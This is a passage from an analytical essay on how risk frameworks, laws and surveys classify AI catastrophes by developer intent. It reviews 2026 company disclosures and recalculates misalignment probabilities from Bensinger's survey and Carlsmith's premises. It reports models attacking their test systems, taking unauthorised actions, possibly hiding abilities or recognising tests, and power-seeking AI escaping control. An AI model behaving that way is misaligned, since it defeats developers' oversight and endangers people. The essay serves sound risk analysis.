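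The repository also sorts risks by subject, which raises a similar problem. One subject is AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of humans, and another is competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Version 3 could belong to either if the company released its system because a rival was close behind. Slattery and colleagues accept that subjects overlap but assign each risk only to the most relevant subject.

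### Sorting by remedy

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by what would reduce them. Besides misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, they have three areas:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The remedy is to keep dangerous capabilities away from such people.
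- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should help.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The remedy often involves new norms or institutions.

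The catastrophe is misalignment in versions 2 and 3, assuming the system knew what it was doing when it escaped. The wording leaves version 4 unclear, because the harm may not go against any intention the developers had. Version 4 more clearly belongs with misalignment when judged by the purpose of the grouping, because engineers would need the same training methods and monitoring to stop the system whether its developers feared the catastrophe or did not mind it.

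Version 5 is not misuse on these definitions, because misuse requires a user who acts against the developer's intent, and here the developer wants the harm. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so this gap is consistent with their classification.

The gap makes sense in a plan a developer wrote for its own work. Shah and colleagues want to train the system well and, in case that fails, to monitor it and restrict its access. Both defences depend on the developer being willing to use them. They mention a "race to the bottom on safety" and call for shared standards to prevent it, but do not include developer indifference among their risk areas.

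Whether version 3 is also a structural risk depends on the company's competitors. If no other company could have built such a system, the company could have prevented the catastrophe by withholding the system, so the risk is not structural. If several rivals would soon have released equally dangerous systems, withholding one might have changed little. The developers' state of mind could be the same in both cases.

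### Looking at the incentives

The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argue that talk of accidents and misuse focuses on the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Taking a structural perspective means also considering how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect decisions about the technology. They compare a catastrophe to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

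Their example of a self-driving car resembles version 3. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

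The engineers did not want anyone to die, but they accepted a danger so their product would look better. Better technology would not have helped much, because they had switched off technology that worked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that reducing such risks also requires changing the incentives, for instance through regulation and legal liability.

However, the example does not meet a strict test of structural risk, because one different decision, leaving the brake on, could have prevented the death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can still use it because they offer structure as a perspective alongside accident and misuse, so the same event can be an accident and have structural causes.

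On their definitions, the catastrophe in versions 2 to 4 is an accident if the system behaved in a way its developers did not intend. But they also define misuse broadly, as using AI "in an unethical manner", and call malicious use only the clearest case. Releasing a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is arguably unethical, so versions 3 and 4 could also count as misuse. This sense of "misuse" differs from the one used for version 5, where the developers wanted the harm.

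Treating structural risk as a third category makes the sorting harder. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, suggests that one could define it as risk where structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague. Bad intentions, incompetence and incentives often contribute to the same disaster, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be "mostly" to blame. In version 3, more skilled engineers, more careful managers or weaker competition might each have been enough to prevent the catastrophe, so there is no obvious way to divide the blame. So when Krueger calls most existential risk from AI structural, he is not ruling out that many developers are also reckless.

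Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate the developer's attitude from the cause of the harm. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks emerge as AI becomes part of society, and no single actor intended them. They list corporate indifference, along with competition and accidents, among the "risk amplifiers" that can make any of these risks more likely or more severe.

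They define indifference as a company knowingly accepting a risk to protect its revenue or market position. They distinguish this from accidents, which happen despite good intentions, and from misuse, in which people cause harm deliberately. Their examples include tobacco companies that kept selling cigarettes after their own research linked smoking to cancer. Version 3 fits this definition well, although its developers thought a catastrophe unlikely, whereas the tobacco companies knew their product was already killing people.

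Under this scheme, the catastrophe in version 3 is misalignment, and indifference made it more likely. This seems the most useful scheme for estimating probabilities, because it counts the catastrophe once and still records why nobody prevented it. The wording is less consistent for version 4. Grey and Segerie first say that misalignment can occur "irrespective of developer intentions", which would include developers who do not mind the outcome, but later say that misalignment risks occur despite good human intentions.

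### Definitions that leave out the developer's aim

Regulators and scientific advisers can often avoid the question of intention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. This description does not mention what the developers wanted, so versions 2 to 4 all qualify if nobody can shut the system down or retrain it. However, the report discusses loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use.

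California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping someone create a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user.

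All three versions appear to meet this definition. A risk can be foreseeable even if the people in charge refused to consider it, so ignoring their testers doesn't exempt the developers in version 2. State of mind does matter elsewhere in the law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

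New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach in the version that legislators passed in June 2025, which the state has since amended. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. One way a model could do this was by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The state of mind in this test is that of a hypothetical human in the model's place, so the developer's own aim is irrelevant.

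That version also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A 10% chance of catastrophe would surely be unreasonable, whether the developers disbelieved it, accepted it or did not care about it.

These definitions suit laws that apply before any harm occurs, when a regulator can examine a company's tests more easily than its motives. They are less suitable for estimating how often alignment fails, because both laws cover harm from weapons that people build with a model's help, which may be misuse of a perfectly aligned system. The probability of a catastrophe in the legal sense therefore includes cases without any misalignment.

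The table compares the results for the original 10% risk and gives the purpose of each scheme.

| Scheme | Deciding question | Version 2: ignore the warning | Version 3: accept the odds | Version 4: do not mind | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | What did the creators expect and intend? | Worse than expected; arguably willful indifference if they avoided looking | Willful indifference | Willful indifference | Finding new risks and suitable policies |
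| Slattery and colleagues | Was the outcome expected? | Unintentional | Intentional if foreseeing a possibility is enough | Intentional if foreseeing a possibility is enough | Comparing risks across frameworks in shared terms |
| Shah and colleagues | Which remedies would help? | Misalignment | Misalignment; also structural if rivals would have done the same | Probably misalignment | Planning a developer's technical safety work |
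| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Which incentives contributed? | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Accident or broad misuse, perhaps with structural causes | Accident or broad misuse, perhaps with structural causes | Widening the range of policies people consider |
| Grey and Segerie | What was the main cause, and what amplified it? | Misalignment; amplified by indifference if they suspected the danger | Misalignment, amplified by indifference | Probably misalignment, amplified by indifference | Teaching AI safety |
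| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: loss of control | Can anyone still control the system? | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Informing policymakers about the evidence |
| California's SB 53 | Was there a foreseeable risk of a large enough disaster? | Covered | Covered | Covered | Making developers disclose how they manage severe risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Did the model cause enough harm by a listed route? | Covered if its conduct would be a serious enough crime | Covered if its conduct would be a serious enough crime | Covered if its conduct would be a serious enough crime | Making large developers guard against severe harm |

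## What is known about developers' beliefs and choices

Applying most of these schemes to a real company requires knowing whether its leaders were unaware of the danger, did not check, accepted the risk, or felt unable to stop alone. Much of the public evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Most of it comes from the companies themselves.

### What leaders say about the risk

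In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will speed up until people can no longer understand or control the systems it produces.

The letter's signatories include people who run these companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list, includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter, so neither could easily claim that its leaders were unaware of the general warning. But signing the letter does not show what they believe about a particular release,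 because someone can think the industry is heading for danger and still think that next month's model is safe.

The letter does not quantify the risk, and a "real risk" could mean 1% or 40%. Judging whether a company's leaders are indifferent to the risk requires knowing both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to advance at a pace that keeps safety practices ahead of what models can do. He presents this as a way to manage risks while staying competitive with China and delivering medical benefits. If he means it, he is weighing a danger against other goals, as the developers in version 3 do. The developers in version 4 would have nothing to weigh, though they might say the same thing in public.

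### What the companies measured before release

It is easier to find out what a company believed about a particular model. When AI companies release a new model, they often publish a system card that reports the tests they ran and how dangerous they judged the model to be.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It said that recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It released the models anyway. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

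Anthropic explains the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026), which treats the misalignment Anthropic knows about separately from misalignment it may have missed. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from the known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often than it believes.

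A developer who rates a risk as low still believes there is some risk. If the rating is sincere, Anthropic most resembles the developers in version 3, but with smaller odds, and how small matters a great deal. Most people would call a 0.1% chance low, but a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance would amount to 8,000.

The list of limitations is also evidence of foresight. If a hidden ability later caused a catastrophe, Anthropic could not say it had never considered the possibility, though it could say it had thought this unlikely.

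OpenAI also described a danger in writing before releasing a model. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that severe harm could come from malicious users or from the model taking unauthorised actions, but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

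It had some grounds for this. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. A developer who believed such results would be close to version 1, in which careful checks suggest that the system is safe. But even if a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent tests, the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 1%.

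Tests can also fail to reveal how severe misalignment is. In a later assessment of several incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, although its earlier system cards had described milder forms. It had therefore foreseen the type of behaviour but underestimated its severity.

A company may also be unaware of a problem because of what it chose to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face hack until a week after it happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. That could have been a reasonable use of limited resources or a failure to check. It would look much more like version 2 if someone had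 asked for wider monitoring and managers had ignored the request.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the closest case to version 2 in the companies' own accounts. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

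These reviewers at least looked at the warnings, and in April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put those back into use only once they were fixed. The developers in version 2 would have had no reason to do this, because they never looked into the danger.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A change in Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk is the best evidence that a company might knowingly accept a serious risk because of its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the rules committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

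Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as a reason against pausing alone, since the total danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

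Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections alone.

Version 3.0 of the policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if that is necessary to match competitors who have all shown they can contain the risk. If only one competitor adopts a better protection, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. The company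 has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 in July.

Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. That nearly describes version 3 in advance, with a competitor close behind. But Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen, so the policy is evidence of what the company was prepared to accept, not that it had already released a model it believed to be that dangerous.

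The appeal to competitors is also weaker than it appears. Suppose that rivals' systems already create a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a company releases one that adds an independent 10% chance. The total rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%, so the company has added 8 percentage points, not much less than the 10 it would have added without rivals. Competition is a good excuse only if holding back would make others' behaviour worse, for instance by leaving the market to someone less careful. Anthropic argues that holding back would have this effect, but the claim is hard to check and Anthropic has a financial interest in making it.

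Anthropic has a fair reply to the charge that it dropped the pledge because it did not care. It could have kept the pledge and defined the required protections so loosely that it would never have had to pause. The company says it rejected this option because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Its openness about the change is some evidence of good faith, but does not show how much danger it would accept.

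The employee letter also says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. As thezvi points out, the letter requests preparation for coordination, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports an emerging consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

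People who did not mind a catastrophe would have no reason to want restrictions, so the letter is evidence against version 4. However, a company that asks for rules that bind everyone gives up little until a government acts. It might also want such rules because they would hold back its competitors.

### Pauses and delays

Companies provide better evidence of their beliefs when they slow down at their own expense. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

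Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that the training pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems. Before the July incident reports, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features.

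OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. The developers in the release example would do the same if they believed the testers and decided to reduce the risk before going ahead.

These decisions can reveal how much a company cares about avoiding catastrophe. If developers knowingly pay *c* solely to reduce the probability of catastrophe by *d*, they must value avoiding it at *c*/*d* or more. For example, if they give up 1 unit of revenue to cut the risk from 10% to 5%, they value avoiding it at 20 units or more. The developers in version 4 would pay nothing to reduce the risk.

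The condition "only for that reason" is hard to meet. Many of the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and a company that cared only about customers, regulators and lawsuits might have paused too. Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence because it came before the July disclosures, but it may also have had a commercial motive, since faulty training tasks can make a product worse. The same is true of the delay to Astra, since few customers would want an agent that takes unauthorised actions.

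A pause does not rule out version 3 either, because a company that will delay two weeks to reduce a risk may not delay two years. Still, one would not expect developers who did not care at all to make any of these decisions.

### Whose state of mind counts

Even if every statement were sincere, a company would not have a single state of mind. The copy of the letter's launch-day list has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 signed anonymously. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree with each other.

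The beliefs of the people who can stop a release matter most. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from competitors, the board and a separate trust must also approve. A worried researcher's memo shows that someone at the company had the information, but not that the people making these decisions read or believed it.

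They may also agree on a release for different reasons. Suppose three executives all vote for one. The first thinks the testers are wrong, the second accepts their 10% figure but fears a rival, and the third does not mind what happens. These executives fit versions 2, 3 and 4 respectively. It would be misleading to say that the company as a whole intended, accepted or ignored anything without first choosing a rule for combining their attitudes.

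Public statements are also less reliable because companies have reasons to make them whether or not they are true. Sounding worried may attract safety-minded staff or encourage regulation that suits the company, while sounding confident may reassure customers. I give more weight to admissions that make a company look bad, such as Anthropic's statement that its reviewers had dismissed valid warnings.

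It is hardest to distinguish a developer that accepts a risk because of competition from one that doesn't care about the risk, since both release the model. They would act differently if the competition disappeared, so Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead could become a useful test. If Anthropic had such a lead, could not show that the risk was contained, and released a highly capable model anyway, it could not blame its rivals. A delay that hurt its business would be strong evidence that it cared. The test is limited because Anthropic itself would judge whether it was ahead.

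### Records that would separate the explanations

Some of the necessary records probably exist. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to share unredacted risk reports with most of its staff. An investigator would also want to see earlier drafts, objections and rejected proposals. The table shows what these might contain under each explanation.

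| Record | Ignored the warning (version 2) | Accepted the odds (version 3) | Felt unable to stop alone (version 3 with a rival) | Did not mind (version 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal estimates of the risk | Leaders received a figure and never followed it up | Leaders discussed the figure and judged the revenue worth it | Leaders compared the figure with the danger from rivals' systems | Leaders believed the figure, but it played no part in the decision |
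| Rejected safety measures | Nobody worked out what they would cost or achieve | Leaders thought they cost too much | Leaders feared that the delay would help a less careful rival | Leaders saw no reason to pay for them, however cheap |
| Plans for a joint slowdown | Leaders saw no need for one | Leaders would join if it cost little | Leaders would join if rivals did | Leaders cared only about its effect on business |

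Rejected safety measures would be especially informative because they put an upper limit on how much the developers cared about a catastrophe. Suppose that engineers proposed a delay costing 3 units that would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. If the developers believed these figures and refused, they must have valued the loss from a catastrophe at less than 3/0.06, or 50 units. If they also refused a measure that achieved the same reduction for 0.3 units, the limit would fall to 5. The calculation fails if they thought the measure would not work, so an investigator would also need to know why they refused.

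## How the classification changes probability estimates

Most of these records are private, so anyone who estimates the probability of alignment failure has to guess how many failures would involve indifferent developers. One respondent to Bensinger's 2021 survey stated how much this guess affected their estimate. That answer leads to a simple rule that also works for estimates by people who never mentioned indifferent developers.

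### The survey and its two questions

Bensinger ran the survey from 3 to 26 May 2021. He sent it to researchers at MIRI and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked representatives of five organisations to pass it on: OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (which funds AI safety work), and two university research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. About 117 people received it and 44 replied.

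He asked how likely they thought it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The two questions named different causes of this loss:

1. "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
2. "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

The median answer was 0.2 for the question about research and 0.3 for the question about deployers' wishes. The means were about 0.3 and 0.4.

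Bensinger did not mention anyone's intentions in the research question. Respondents were told to compare the actual future with that of a similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety, for example by having ten thousand top researchers work on it for 200 years before AGI arrived. They could do this without deciding what the developers intended, but they did have to consider whether developers would use the research. One respondent was unsure whether to count cases where some people do enough research and others don't know about it, don't care or apply it badly, but decided to count them and answered 0.68.

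Bensinger originally planned to ask only about research. He added the other question because Carl Shulman, who gave him feedback on the survey, proposed something like it.

He also advised caution about the results. People's views may have influenced whether they replied, and some respondents may have known that he considered the risk high. The answers are now more than five years old, so they are better evidence of how wording affects estimates than of how likely a catastrophe is.

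### From a broad estimate to a narrow one

The respondent who expected uncaring deployers answered 0.98 to the research question and 0.96 to the question about deployers' wishes. The second answer would have been about 0.85 if it had excluded catastrophes caused by uncaring deployers.

The estimate of 0.96 is broad because it includes failures with indifferent deployers, while 0.85 is narrow because it leaves them out. The difference, 0.11, is the probability of a failure with indifferent deployers. Dividing it by the broad estimate gives the indifferent share, *s*, which is 0.11/0.96, or about 0.115. The general rule is:

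narrow estimate = broad estimate × (1 − *s*)

Leaving out the indifferent cases reduces the odds of alignment failure from 24 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, and raises the chance of avoiding it from 4% to 15%. The probability of catastrophe stays the same, because the 0.11 removed from alignment failure has moved to another category.

If only this respondent had switched to the narrow reading, the mean answer of all 44 people would have fallen by 0.0025. The effect would be much larger if everyone switched and thought indifferent developers were common. The table uses the median answer of 0.3 as the broad estimate and applies three values of *s*. The only one of these values taken from the survey is 0.115, which comes from one respondent.

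| Indifferent share (*s*) | Narrow estimate | Probability moved to another category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The same share reduces the odds much more when the original estimate is high. An *s* of 0.115 reduces the odds by about 76% for someone who starts at 0.96, but by only about 16% for someone who starts at 0.3. People who think a catastrophe is nearly certain should therefore be especially clear about what their estimates include.

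The size of *s* also depends on which developers the narrow estimate leaves out. Suppose that developers who dismissed a warning (version 2) account for 20% of the probability of alignment failure, those who accepted the odds (version 3) for 25%, and those who did not mind the outcome (version 4) for 5%. If the broad estimate is 0.3, leaving out only version 4 gives 0.285, leaving out versions 3 and 4 gives 0.21, and leaving out all three gives 0.15. If harm counts as intended only when developers aim at it, all three versions are unintended and the estimate stays at 0.3.

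### Excluding careless developers or assuming careful ones

People can set indifferent developers aside in two ways, which can give very different estimates. They can exclude failures with indifferent developers from the total, as the rule above does, or they can condition on developers who care and ask how likely failure would be if the developers were careful.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developers are indifferent. Alignment has a 98% chance of failing if they are, and a 94% chance if they are not.

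- **Total:** (0.5 × 0.98) + (0.5 × 0.94) = 0.96.
- **Excluding indifferent developers:** 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47.
- **Conditioning on developers who care:** 0.94.

Here *s* is 0.49/0.96, or about 0.51, so excluding the cases where developers are indifferent roughly halves the estimate, from 0.96 to 0.47. Dividing 0.47 by the 0.5 probability that the developers care gives the conditional estimate, 0.94. This is close to the original 0.96 because careful developers fail almost as often as indifferent ones.

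The 0.47 is the right figure for dividing the total risk among its causes, but a careful company that wants to know how dangerous its own project is needs the 0.94. If it used 0.47 by mistake, it would put its chance of success at 53%, when the real chance was 6%.

The indifferent share, *s*, also affects how much a new alignment technique would reduce risk, regardless of whether the remaining failures are called "misalignment" or "recklessness". Suppose a technique would prevent 80% of failures among developers who use it, and indifferent developers never do. It would reduce a total risk of 0.30 to about 0.09 if *s* is 0.115, to 0.18 if *s* is 0.5, and to only about 0.28 if *s* is 0.9.

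### A large chance with a small effect

The respondent saw "a large chance" that deployers would not care, yet leaving those cases out lowered the estimate by only 0.11.

If 85% is the probability that the deployers care and alignment still fails, the probability that they care must be at least 85%, so the probability that they don't care is at most 15%. It must also be at least 11%, because the respondent removed that much probability. Few people would call a probability between 11% and 15% large, although someone might if they were comparing it with one close to zero.

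The respondent described not counting these deaths as unintended, which sounds more like excluding them than conditioning on deployers who care. Conditioning is still possible, but it would require a large chance that the deployers don't care. If 0.85 is the probability of failure given that they care, that chance would have to be at least 73% (0.11/0.15), even if failure were certain with uncaring deployers.

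They may instead have been thinking of several deployers. If three companies each have an independent 50% chance of being indifferent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are and an 87.5% chance that at least one is. Someone who excluded only the cases where every company was indifferent could consistently assign each company a large chance of indifference and still remove only 0.11.

Another possibility is that the respondent excluded only some of the catastrophes with uncaring deployers. With a 50% chance of indifference and a 96% chance of failure, these catastrophes would have a total probability of 0.48, of which the respondent would have reclassified less than a quarter. The rest might still count as unintended because the system failed to do the job its deployers gave it.

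Or the numbers may be rough. Many respondents told Bensinger that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, and "might be more like 0.85" does not sound like a careful calculation. The figure of 0.115 is useful as a worked example, but not as a measurement of how often indifferent developers would be involved.

### Respondents who read the question differently

Other ambiguities in the question changed people's answers more than this one did. One respondent answered 0.56 to the question about deployers' wishes, reading it as asking about AI systems that do things "systematically bad for the overall value of the future", but said they would answer 0.38 if they took the words literally. The two readings differ because deployers may want something bad, in which case a system that disobeys them could make the future better. The first reading is closer to an outcome-based definition of misalignment,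 and switching to an intention-based one reduced the estimate by about a third.

Another respondent answered 50% but thought that the most plausible narrow reading might give 15%, a relative reduction of 70%. They were concerned about cases that fit the wording in a trivial way. For example, people may need advanced AI to achieve a nearly ideal future. If nobody ever builds it, the future falls short and no AI system has done what people wanted, but it would be odd to call that misalignment.

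The questions were also ambiguous about the outcome. A respondent who gave 0.2 to both pointed out that a future "drastically less" good than it could have been might still be far better than the present. They would have given a lower probability for the destruction of the world alone, so their answer was a compromise between the two readings. People who agree about what developers intend can therefore give different estimates because they have different outcomes in mind.

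Several respondents also thought that builders might not apply safety research, which bears more directly on *s*:

| Research question | Deployers' wishes question | Respondent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | Builders might not follow what the research recommends |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | Builders might not follow the researchers' blueprint |
| 0.26 | 0.66 | Builders might apply a solution badly or not at all; safety might cost too much capability under competition; alignment might be impossible |

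The respondent who answered 0.15 and 0.3 explained that they had assumed the researchers would hand over a blueprint to whoever built AGI. If the researchers built the system themselves, the respondent's answer to the research question would also rise to about 0.3. So this respondent apparently thought that about half of the risk would remain if the research was excellent but other people built the system.

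That half is not a reliable estimate of *s*, because builders can ignore advice without being indifferent. They might misunderstand it, never receive it, or sincerely think it is wrong. The gap of 0.40 in the last row is even harder to interpret, because the respondent gave three reasons for it without saying how much each contributed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, from power-seeking AI by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

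| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Does it depend on what counts as unintended? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | No |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | No |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes |
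| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Yes, because it refers to the power-seeking in premise 4 |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Only because it assumes the earlier premises |

The word "unintended" appears in premises 3 and 4 of the list that opens his report. When he assigns the probabilities later, he uses "misaligned" instead, which by his definition includes being unintended. Multiplying the probabilities gives:

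0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514

This is his total of roughly 5%.

Carlsmith's estimate is broad because he counts power-seeking as unintended even if the designers foresaw it, and he discusses people who take that risk when explaining his probabilities. Under premise 3, he suggests that competition and differences in social responsibility could make some people willing to knowingly deploy systems that are or may be misaligned. Under premise 4, he expects less responsible actors to start using these systems despite the danger, which would pressure others to do the same.

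He raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, but his note does not give new probabilities for the individual premises. The table shows the rule applied to both totals. The last column's figures are minimums because he said only that the new total was above 10%.

| Indifferent share (*s*) | Original total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | More than 10% |
| 0.115 | 4.5% | More than 8.9% |
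| 0.5 | 2.6% | More than 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | More than 1% |

Whether the change matters depends on *s*. Carlsmith says he would probably add a percentage point or two to his original total for scenarios that do not fit all six premises, and that small differences are "in the noise anyway". A fall from 5.1% to 4.5% is well within that noise, but a fall to 0.5% is not.

The calculation should apply the factor 1 − *s* only once, even though premises 3 and 4 both contain the word "unintended". Applying it to both would remove the same developers twice and, with an *s* of 0.5, reduce the total to 1.3% instead of 2.6%.

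The share must also be a share of the catastrophes at the end of the argument, where indifferent developers may be more common than at an earlier step. Suppose they cause half of the trillion-dollar failures in premise 4, and 50% of their failures go on to disempower humanity, perhaps because they do less to correct them, compared with 30% of other developers' failures. The average is still Carlsmith's 40%, but indifferent developers now account for 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, of the catastrophes. The narrow estimate is then about 1.9%, rather than the 2.6% that a 50% share would give.

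Premise 5 complicates this further because Carlsmith considers the combined effect of many systems. If one careful company's system and one indifferent company's system disempower humanity together, someone has to decide whether to exclude the whole catastrophe. As in the example with three companies, *s* could be small if a catastrophe is excluded only when every company involved is indifferent, and large if one indifferent company is enough.

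### Later surveys of AI researchers

Most of the well-known later estimates avoid these problems because they do not ask what developers intended. Katja Grace, who described Bob and his business-strategy system, also leads surveys of AI researchers for the organisation AI Impacts. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants.

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered the survey's general question gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question concerns only the outcome and whether AI caused it, so the catastrophe in the release example, if severe enough, would count in all five versions, including the one where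 the developers wanted it.

Another version of the question was about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. Versions 2 to 4 would count under this wording, as they do under other definitions based on loss of control.

The control question adds a condition about the cause, so a consistent person should give it a probability no higher than the general question's. Grey and Segerie report a mean estimate of 14.4% for a third version, which set a time limit of 100 years. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Disputes about intention can't explain this range, since none of these versions mentions intention.

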